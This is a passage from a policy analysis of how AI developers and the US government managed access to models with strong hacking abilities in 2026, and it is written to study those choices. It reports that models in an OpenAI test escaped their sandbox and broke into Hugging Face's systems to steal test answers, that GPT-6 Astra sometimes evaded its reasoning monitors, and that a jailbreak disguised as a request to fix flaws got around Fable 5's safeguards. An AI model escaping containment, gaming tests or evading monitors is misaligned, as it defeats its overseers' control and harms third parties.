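|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
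| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their work. A small testing firm without other recognised credentials can get Red Team Access only if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. Applicants for the top level go through a review that involves the US government. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It bans some activities, such as extortion, at every level.

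Vetting keeps out people with no credible reason to use the model, but it can't guarantee that an approved firm has no dishonest employee or stolen password. That risk grows with the number of organisations in the programme. To take invented figures, if each organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance a month of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one such case each month would be 18 per cent with 200 organisations and 86 per cent with 2,000. Any programme large enough to reach most defenders will probably let in a few attackers. The developer then has to notice them and close their accounts, which it can do only while the model runs on computers it controls.

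Another approach is to give people the model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return results such as suggested patches, so the user can't ask for an exploit. This could reach far more defenders than giving access only to those who have been individually vetted. It offers less protection when a customer scans a copy of somebody else's open-source program, because a suggested patch also reveals where the flaw is.

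### OpenAI's wider circle

OpenAI has opened its restricted models to more people. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who have earned more trust. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces under its Daybreak programme, about ten times as many as had joined Glasswing by June.

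Daybreak has two levels. Blue offers OpenAI's main models for ordinary defensive work, while Red offers specialised models for tasks such as simulating attacks. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a few Red customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. Shao reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. To use the exploits, an attacker must already have an ordinary account on the computer, but can then take full control of it, which is a good reason to limit who gets the model first.

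Google runs a similar scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

OpenAI bases its programme on the idea of a "defender's window", the limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before strong attacking abilities become widely available. Greg Brockman, the company's president, used the phrase in August, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* developed it into policy proposals on 21 October. OpenAI describes the defenders' advantage as "potentially temporary".

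OpenAI has a commercial reason to stress urgency, because the argument also helps it sell security products, which it sees as an important route to more business customers. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* also quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that malicious groups can cause real harm with mid-tier models, which limits what restricting the best models can achieve.

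### When safeguards stop the defender

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when their safeguards were reduced. The models got out of the environment meant to isolate them and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), they did it to steal the test's answers.

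Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted alarm system noticed the break-in, leaving staff to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. They sent the records to leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) later reported were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Because it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, the login details in the records never left the company.

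Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defence, and ORF Middle East, a think tank, used it to argue that open models should be a defence priority. Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

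The safeguards failed because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A programme that had already verified Hugging Face might have solved that. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of work, but its two-day target for approval is too slow for an attack that spreads over a weekend, so companies need to apply in advance. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman gives the same advice about OpenAI's programme.

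### What open weights change

Publishing a model's weights gives both defenders and attackers a tool that nobody can refuse them or take away, and nobody monitors how attackers use it. Because a released model can't be recalled, the developer can give defenders a head start only by letting software makers use the model before release.

A developer can also try to leave dangerous skills out of the model, for instance by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This may have only a limited effect, because much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its programming ability, which developers want to keep. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model on the missing material. Filtering could still make the model less useful to attackers who can't retrain it.

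Open-weight models also limit how long any head start lasts. AISI's July estimate put them four to seven months behind the best models in hacking ability, and Brockman wrote in August that they were only a few months behind. Applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its first partners on 7 April, AISI's estimate means that attackers could download something comparable between early August and early November. The head start then depends heavily on when a defender got access to a model of that strength:

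| Date of access | Head start if the lag is four months | Head start if the lag is seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, like the first Glasswing partners | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 June, like the second group | 2 months | 5 months |
| 3 September, when OpenAI announced its programme for small defenders | None | 2 months |

The dates are rough because the lag measured on tests may differ from the lag in real attacks. Defenders who join late may also get a newer model than Mythos Preview, which would give them a new lead. But a developer that adds defenders in stages should count the head start from when the last important group gets access, not from when the first partners are announced.

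### Wide access or holding back?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks restrictions like these make people less safe. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he argues that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, and that they control the software under attack, so they can check that software before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation without it, while defenders are losing and have good reason to adopt new tools quickly.

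He also argues that restricting closed models does little to hinder attackers. They can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and they are unlikely to depend on a commercial service whose staff may be watching. He therefore wants developers to make strong hacking abilities widely available in closed models, monitor users and respond quickly to abuse.

Anthropic based its case for holding back, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, on a similar forecast. It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted to use that time to help defenders adapt. It thought general access was too dangerous until it had safeguards that could prevent misuse.

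Saxe and Anthropic both want defenders to have the best models and accept monitoring. They disagree about what should happen when a stranger asks a closed model to write an exploit. Saxe would apparently let the model help, then act against the user if they turn out to be an attacker. Anthropic blocks the request until the user has passed a check.

Saxe's claim about monitored services is too strong. The low-skilled attacker in GAO's example, who broke into many devices, used several commercial AI services, and AI companies have reported criminals and state-linked groups among their users. Those reports suggest that monitoring catches some of these users, but it has to be fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through AISI's test network took about five hours, so an investigator who reads an alert the next morning could be too late.

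His point about skilled attackers leaves out the moderately skilled ones, whom Shevlane and Dafoe expected to gain most. The record on patching, at least among open-source projects, also gives little support to the hope that defenders will use new tools faster than attackers.

Saxe also points out that the crisis predicted by supporters of restriction had not arrived. That was a fair description of the public evidence at the time, which mostly showed AI improving familiar methods such as fraudulent emails. But the absence of a crisis doesn't settle the dispute, because developers had been restricting their strongest models during the same months, and it is unclear whether there would have been more attacks without those restrictions.

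Some evidence also counts against holding a model back. Hugging Face's staff lost access to help when they needed it. A head start is of little use to a software maker that can't write or ship patches any faster, and a longer delay doesn't give it more programmers. The best evidence for holding back is still Firefox, whose maker had enough staff to fix 271 flaws before the public could use the model that found them.

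Blocking strangers from using a model to write exploits seems justified for the first months after a large jump in ability, when few attackers have an alternative. How many months depends on how quickly patches arrive relative to exploits. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, the block hinders defenders as much as before but protects them much less. Developers should then relax it, so they need to keep measuring how far open-weight models lag behind.

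Saxe argues for more American open-weight models mainly because he worries about dependence on Chinese ones. He fears that if American companies leave this market, models under the indirect control of the Chinese government will run commands on servers throughout the democracies. He accepts that stronger open models would help some attackers but thinks dependence is by far the greater danger, though he doesn't estimate either risk. However, a company could address much of his concern without publishing its best hacking model. An American open-weight model about as capable as the Chinese ones already available would give defenders an alternative and add little to what attackers can do.

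### Do small organisations benefit?

A small clinic that has never heard of Glasswing can still benefit from it. If the clinic uses Firefox with automatic updates, it has already received Mozilla's fixes. Giving early access to the makers of widely used software is therefore an efficient way to protect people who have no security staff.

But updates solve only part of the problem. Brockman asked a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it reported 13 issues, including an unencrypted connection and settings that let strangers forge emails from him. No software maker could have fixed those settings for him. The model then spent an hour correcting the issues, which is encouraging because the work required no special access. But Brockman runs an AI company, and a clinic's receptionist would probably not have known to ask for such a check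 or whether to approve the changes.

Suppose the clinic has 40 weaknesses, 25 in software it buys and 15 in its own settings, and software makers with a head start fix 20 of the 25. If the clinic installs every update, it still has 20 weaknesses, 15 of them in its settings. If it installs none, it still has all 40 and is in more danger than before, because attackers can study the patches to learn how to break in. So a head start for large companies can harm small organisations that don't update, even though it helps those that do.

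Some programmes now try to help small organisations directly. On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, to be used within about six months, starting in the United States. Water and electricity companies, local governments and community banks have priority. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help secure open-source software, on which small organisations also depend.

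A water system that receives credits to use a model still has to install updates on its old pump controllers. OpenAI recognises that access is useful only with training and support, and it is running a trial with MS-ISAC, which shares threat warnings and other help among thousands of American public bodies. The trial gives a first group of local governments and water systems guided training and practical help in checking and fixing what the model finds. The number of weaknesses these defenders repair will be a better measure of the programme than the number of accounts they open.

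## How do AI companies make the judgement now?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules under which they chose who would get their strongest models. Most large developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. The nonprofit METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set capability thresholds, and nine had set conditions for stopping a release.

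### From test to release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests, for instance by outside experts.
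3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work.
4. The group recommends release, further testing or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. OpenAI publishes the results and its reasoning, sometimes with parts removed.

OpenAI's process covers only severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that helped gangs break into a few hundred more clinics a year could do a lot of harm without reaching that level. OpenAI has safeguards against lesser harms, but they are not part of this process.

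Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties the analysis less closely to individual releases. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then approve the report and decide what to develop and release. The report has to explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. Gains to defenders could count as benefits, but the policy includes no method for measuring them.

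Companies can rarely tell from test scores whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model could help novices make known biological weapons, with pass marks based on experts' performance. GPT-6 Astra passed two and failed one. On the fourth, where the pass mark was 80 per cent, it scored 63 per cent if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90 per cent if they counted as right ones.

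The model scored below the pass mark on all four tests for the next threshold, which involved predicting how proteins and viruses behave. OpenAI set three of the pass marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that this was difficult. Its Safety Advisory Group therefore has to weigh all the evidence.

### What the thresholds measure

The table summarises the thresholds of three leading companies. Google DeepMind's biology threshold comes from version 3.0 of its framework, which METR reviewed in December 2025. Its cyber threshold dates from spring 2025.

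| Company | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Builds zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
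| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic training make and use weapons that could be catastrophic; a higher threshold covers new weapons | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more |

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra under its *Preparedness Framework*, although its *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers. Google has an early warning level below its threshold, to give itself time to prepare. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed the warning level for cyberattacks.

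Every threshold in the table is based on how much a model could help an attacker, or what it could do in an attacker's place, and none depends on how much it could help defenders. OpenAI comes closest to considering defenders, because it justifies its High cyber threshold with the concern that such a model "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". But a model that automates attacks would reach High even if it helped defenders far more than attackers.

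These thresholds are a reasonable way to decide when to be careful, since a company can test a model's attack ability much faster than it can find out how defenders would use the model. They are less useful for deciding how to release the model. Suppose two models write exploits equally well, but one can patch 90 per cent of the flaws it is given and the other only 20 per cent. Both would cross the same threshold, although software makers would gain much more from early access to the better patcher.

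The thresholds also use a different baseline from assessments of marginal risk. OpenAI's High biology threshold uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's biology threshold uses a world without generative AI. Comparing models with these fixed baselines measures how much help AI has added in total, but not how much one more release would add.

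### A rating based on the balance

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, and rated it against similar models that people could already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines the lowest rating, Limited, as meaning that the model causes "no material shift in the offense-defense balance" and adds nothing significant to the dangers that similar open-weight models already pose. The highest rating, Critical, is for a model that contributes decisively to a severe attack on critical infrastructure, or to a broad weakening of defences, in a way that existing models could not. Reflection rated Beam Limited for cyber offence.

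Of these definitions, Reflection's comes closest to what a company needs when deciding whether to release a model, because it concerns the change the model causes. Comparing Beam with other open-weight models also makes sense, since an attacker who wanted a model without working safeguards could already download one of those.

The evidence covers attackers much better than defenders. Reflection gave Beam 50 hacking challenges made by Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. The two best models solved 31 of the 50. Since attackers could already download stronger models, Beam probably adds little to what they can do, and the Limited rating is plausible.

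The technical report mentions "the benefit that open release brings to defenders" but does not measure it. Beam beat every other Western open-weight model on the hacking challenges, so it might help the defenders Saxe was concerned about, who avoid Chinese models. Reflection could have tested this by measuring whether Beam patches flaws better than the models those defenders use now.

Reflection also rated Beam as Limited for biological weapons, based partly on a small trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56.

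Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody attempted the task without AI, and ten people per model were too few to tell whether the one high score was a fluke. The trial is better evidence that Beam is not much more helpful than Kimi K3, which is the comparison the rating requires.

### How the baseline rises

Each release changes what later models are compared with. Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models in biology, and the next developer can add Beam to the list. Beam ranked first on one test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, with 61 per cent against 60.7 for the runner-up. That lead is negligible, but small leads can add up over successive releases.

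Suppose developers consider an increase material only if a new model solves more than five extra challenges out of 50. The best open-weight model solves 31, and the next four open-weight releases solve 35, 39, 43 and 47. Each developer can truthfully report no material change from the previous model, although attackers can now download a model that solves 16 more challenges than the first.

A fixed baseline would show the increase from 31 to 47, but it would also make the last release look responsible for all of it. Developers should therefore report both comparisons. If a model adds little to what its rivals already offer but a lot to what was available two years ago, the main problem is the series of releases, and one developer holding back will not solve it.

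OpenAI and Anthropic have rules for cases where a rival's model has already raised the risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It has to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, have to approve a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends in large part on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. These rules make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but a less careful developer can still influence how much protection OpenAI provides.

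### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety framework probably had no cyber threshold when the company restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April. The July 2026 version has none, and its list of changes doesn't include the removal of one since the company rewrote the framework in February. The framework therefore doesn't support Zhang's use of Mythos as an example of a company withholding a model from the public because it crossed a high threshold in its safety framework.

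The restriction seems to have been a separate judgement, which the policy allowed. Five days earlier, possibly by coincidence, Anthropic had clarified that it might pause a release even when its commitments about competitors did not require it to.

Anthropic's stated reasons were to give defenders a head start before similar abilities spread and to wait for better safeguards. These reasons were mostly about the offence-defence balance. They are much closer to Landolt and colleagues' game than to a capability threshold, because they concern who gets the model first.

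However, Anthropic seems to have ended the restriction more because of its safeguards than because of defenders' progress. It released Fable 5 nine weeks later, when most of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects probably still had no patch. Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model, which made the release less risky. The defenders' head start continues after the public release unless attackers can get around the safeguards, in which case it ends much earlier than Anthropic intended.

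### Why OpenAI released a "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. The company later concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

According to the system card, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorised some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown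 flaws.

OpenAI's security experts also gave the model real, well-protected software to attack and supervised it without offering hints. The model took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user account, it took full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

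Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests. OpenAI's threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the system card describes only one browser and one operating system when it covers the experts' tests. Rating the model Critical was therefore a fairly cautious reading of the evidence.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule for such a model. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, let other work continue, and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

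OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the protections for this model and concludes that they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It does not set out a general Critical standard that an outsider could use to check that conclusion.

Some of the protections improved. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreaks asking for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relies on automatic filters and account monitoring. In tests that tempted the models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never tried.

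OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the new model is harder to monitor. The model has more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

These documents mention defenders mainly as a reason to give people access. In August OpenAI wrote that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do, and in September it called this "a central pillar of our safety approach". OpenAI planned to open advanced security work first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards for everyone else could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

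Neither *Path to Astra* nor the system card's cyber tests estimate how much defenders would gain. The tests measure how well the model finds flaws, exploits them and works out how programs function, but not how well it patches flaws. OpenAI asked the model to write patches for the flaws it found in the experts' tests. Counting how many of those patches worked would have been an easy way to start measuring the benefit to defenders.

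### What an outside reviewer found

Outsiders can test a model or review the company's reasoning. Irregular and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic is trying out external reviews of its Risk Reports. Its policy requires a full review only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers see an almost complete version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticism.

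In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of their training or safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

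The review concerned misalignment, not misuse, so it is not evidence that Anthropic misjudged how Mythos Preview or Fable 5 would affect attackers and defenders.

One of its findings is still relevant to misuse. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had left out of the public version. Claims about safeguards against hackers also rest largely on companies' own tests, and readers of the public documents can't tell whether the unpublished results are worse.

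METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic is much less reassuring about hacking. OpenAI has already rated a model as Critical, so a company with a similar model can't argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage. The company has to show that its safeguards hold, or that defenders have fixed enough flaws to withstand the attacks.

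## What happened when the US government intervened in 2026?

For nearly two years, American officials had tested some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release under voluntary agreements, but the companies decided what to release. That changed in June 2026. Within six weeks the government set up a review process for powerful models, forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and got OpenAI to delay the public release of one of its models.

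### The executive order

Mythos Preview's hacking ability prompted the White House to act, though officials argued for weeks about how strict the rules should be. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out this process:

- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold.
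- The NSA's director consults other officials and has the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Officials and the developer choose together which partners get the model early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

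The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. Many accounts, including one by S&P Global (2026), describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If the order had already applied when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April, officials could have had the model from 8 March, three months before the public got the comparable Fable 5. Heath points out in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security) that the order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model to themselves.

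The review also delays defenders. Officials can use the 30 days to test the model and perhaps to protect their own systems, but a software maker like Mozilla has to wait. Open-weight models keep improving in the meantime. If they trail the best models by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, a 30-day review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of the time software makers could be ahead.

The NSA's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also doesn't require an estimate of how much a model would help defenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the assessment as covering both offensive and defensive uses, and the NSA may well measure a model's ability to patch flaws. But the order doesn't tell the director to weigh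 that against the help a model gives attackers.

A separate part of the order directs agencies to help defenders. They are to create a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could speed up the slowest steps in defence, although the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget. The order does not link this work to the review, so a model can go through all 30 days of review without anyone checking whether hospitals have fixed the flaws it can find.

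### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

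The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had reportedly first asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

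The intervention was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic later added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

A programmer who maintains the software would make the same request, so the wording doesn't show whether a maintainer or an attacker is asking. The model has to find a flaw before fixing it, and an attacker with a copy of the code can use the answer as a list of targets.

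Anthropic argued that the marginal risk was negligible. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, the flaws in Amazon's report were a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5. The bypass could still have been dangerous, because a method that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, says the bypass didn't expose any such ability, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

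After the dispute, Anthropic proposed that companies and governments score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's method would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. It could score high on the last two, since a plain request to fix flaws needs little skill and is easy to think of. These scores would have clarified what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. But they measure only the help an attacker gets, so officials would have to estimate separately what defenders lose when a company blocks the method.

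### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. He added that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. No other department had reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law didn't require such a review.

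His explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's tests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings, and the researchers may have reached them only after 12 June. But if the original safeguards were that strong, CAISI's work does little to explain the ban.

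Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gives a more convincing reason, citing an official who spoke to Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic made a similar case for holding back Mythos Preview in April, when it wanted to give defenders time to prepare.

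Anthropic's April plan gave defenders the model, while the June order took Mythos 5 away from them. In the terms of Landolt and colleagues' game, the government imposed an embargo instead of giving defenders a head start. Defenders could still use older models and install patches during those weeks, though the government hasn't disclosed how much its agencies got done.

Ferren reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that officials were reacting both to the jailbreak and to news that unauthorised people had used restricted models. If this happened, it would be a better reason to tighten access to Mythos 5 than to withdraw Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards.

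### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Bove, the list had over 100 organisations, all companies in the United States or federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so the government now decided which defenders could use Anthropic's strongest model.

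The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic was still discussing Mythos 5 with officials on behalf of its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

Anthropic's main technical change was a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CyberScoop concluded that this would probably make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

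The filter probably changed the offence-defence balance very little, because attackers and defenders can both find simple flaws with one of the other models that Anthropic tested. The filter could matter only if the same method would also have found flaws that those models can't, in which case both sides have lost something valuable.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the ban on Anthropic's. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices then asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

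OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. It is unclear how much say officials had over who took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, says the customers needed case-by-case approval.

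OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the norm, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. It also made an unusually direct claim about the balance between attack and defence, writing that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out a whole attack. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the parts an exploit needs, but didn't build a complete exploit by itself.

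That comparison isn't quite fair, because the defender is a human with the model's help, while the attacker is the model alone. A skilled attacker could take the bug and the half-finished exploit and do the rest by hand. OpenAI also reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much output. This supports the officials' view that the two models had similar abilities.

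CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company announced the public launch on 7 July and released the model two days later, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied having approved anything, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

Unlike Anthropic's partners during the ban, the partners in the preview got a head start, but it lasted only thirteen days. That could be enough to test safeguards or warn a few agencies, but probably not to fix much software. In Landolt and colleagues' game, defenders with Mythos Preview need about ten weeks to find one flaw and ship a patch.

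### A framework kept secret

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that they met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish the framework. The Next Web explains that the test and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not.

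Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, developers have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they plan to release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

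The scheme exempts open models, the only ones that can't be withdrawn after release the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The exemption may do little harm for now, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme. It would matter much more if an American company released the weights of a model as strong as the best closed ones.

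Many details were still unsettled in September. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that its sources didn't know who would review the models or how to define a covered one.

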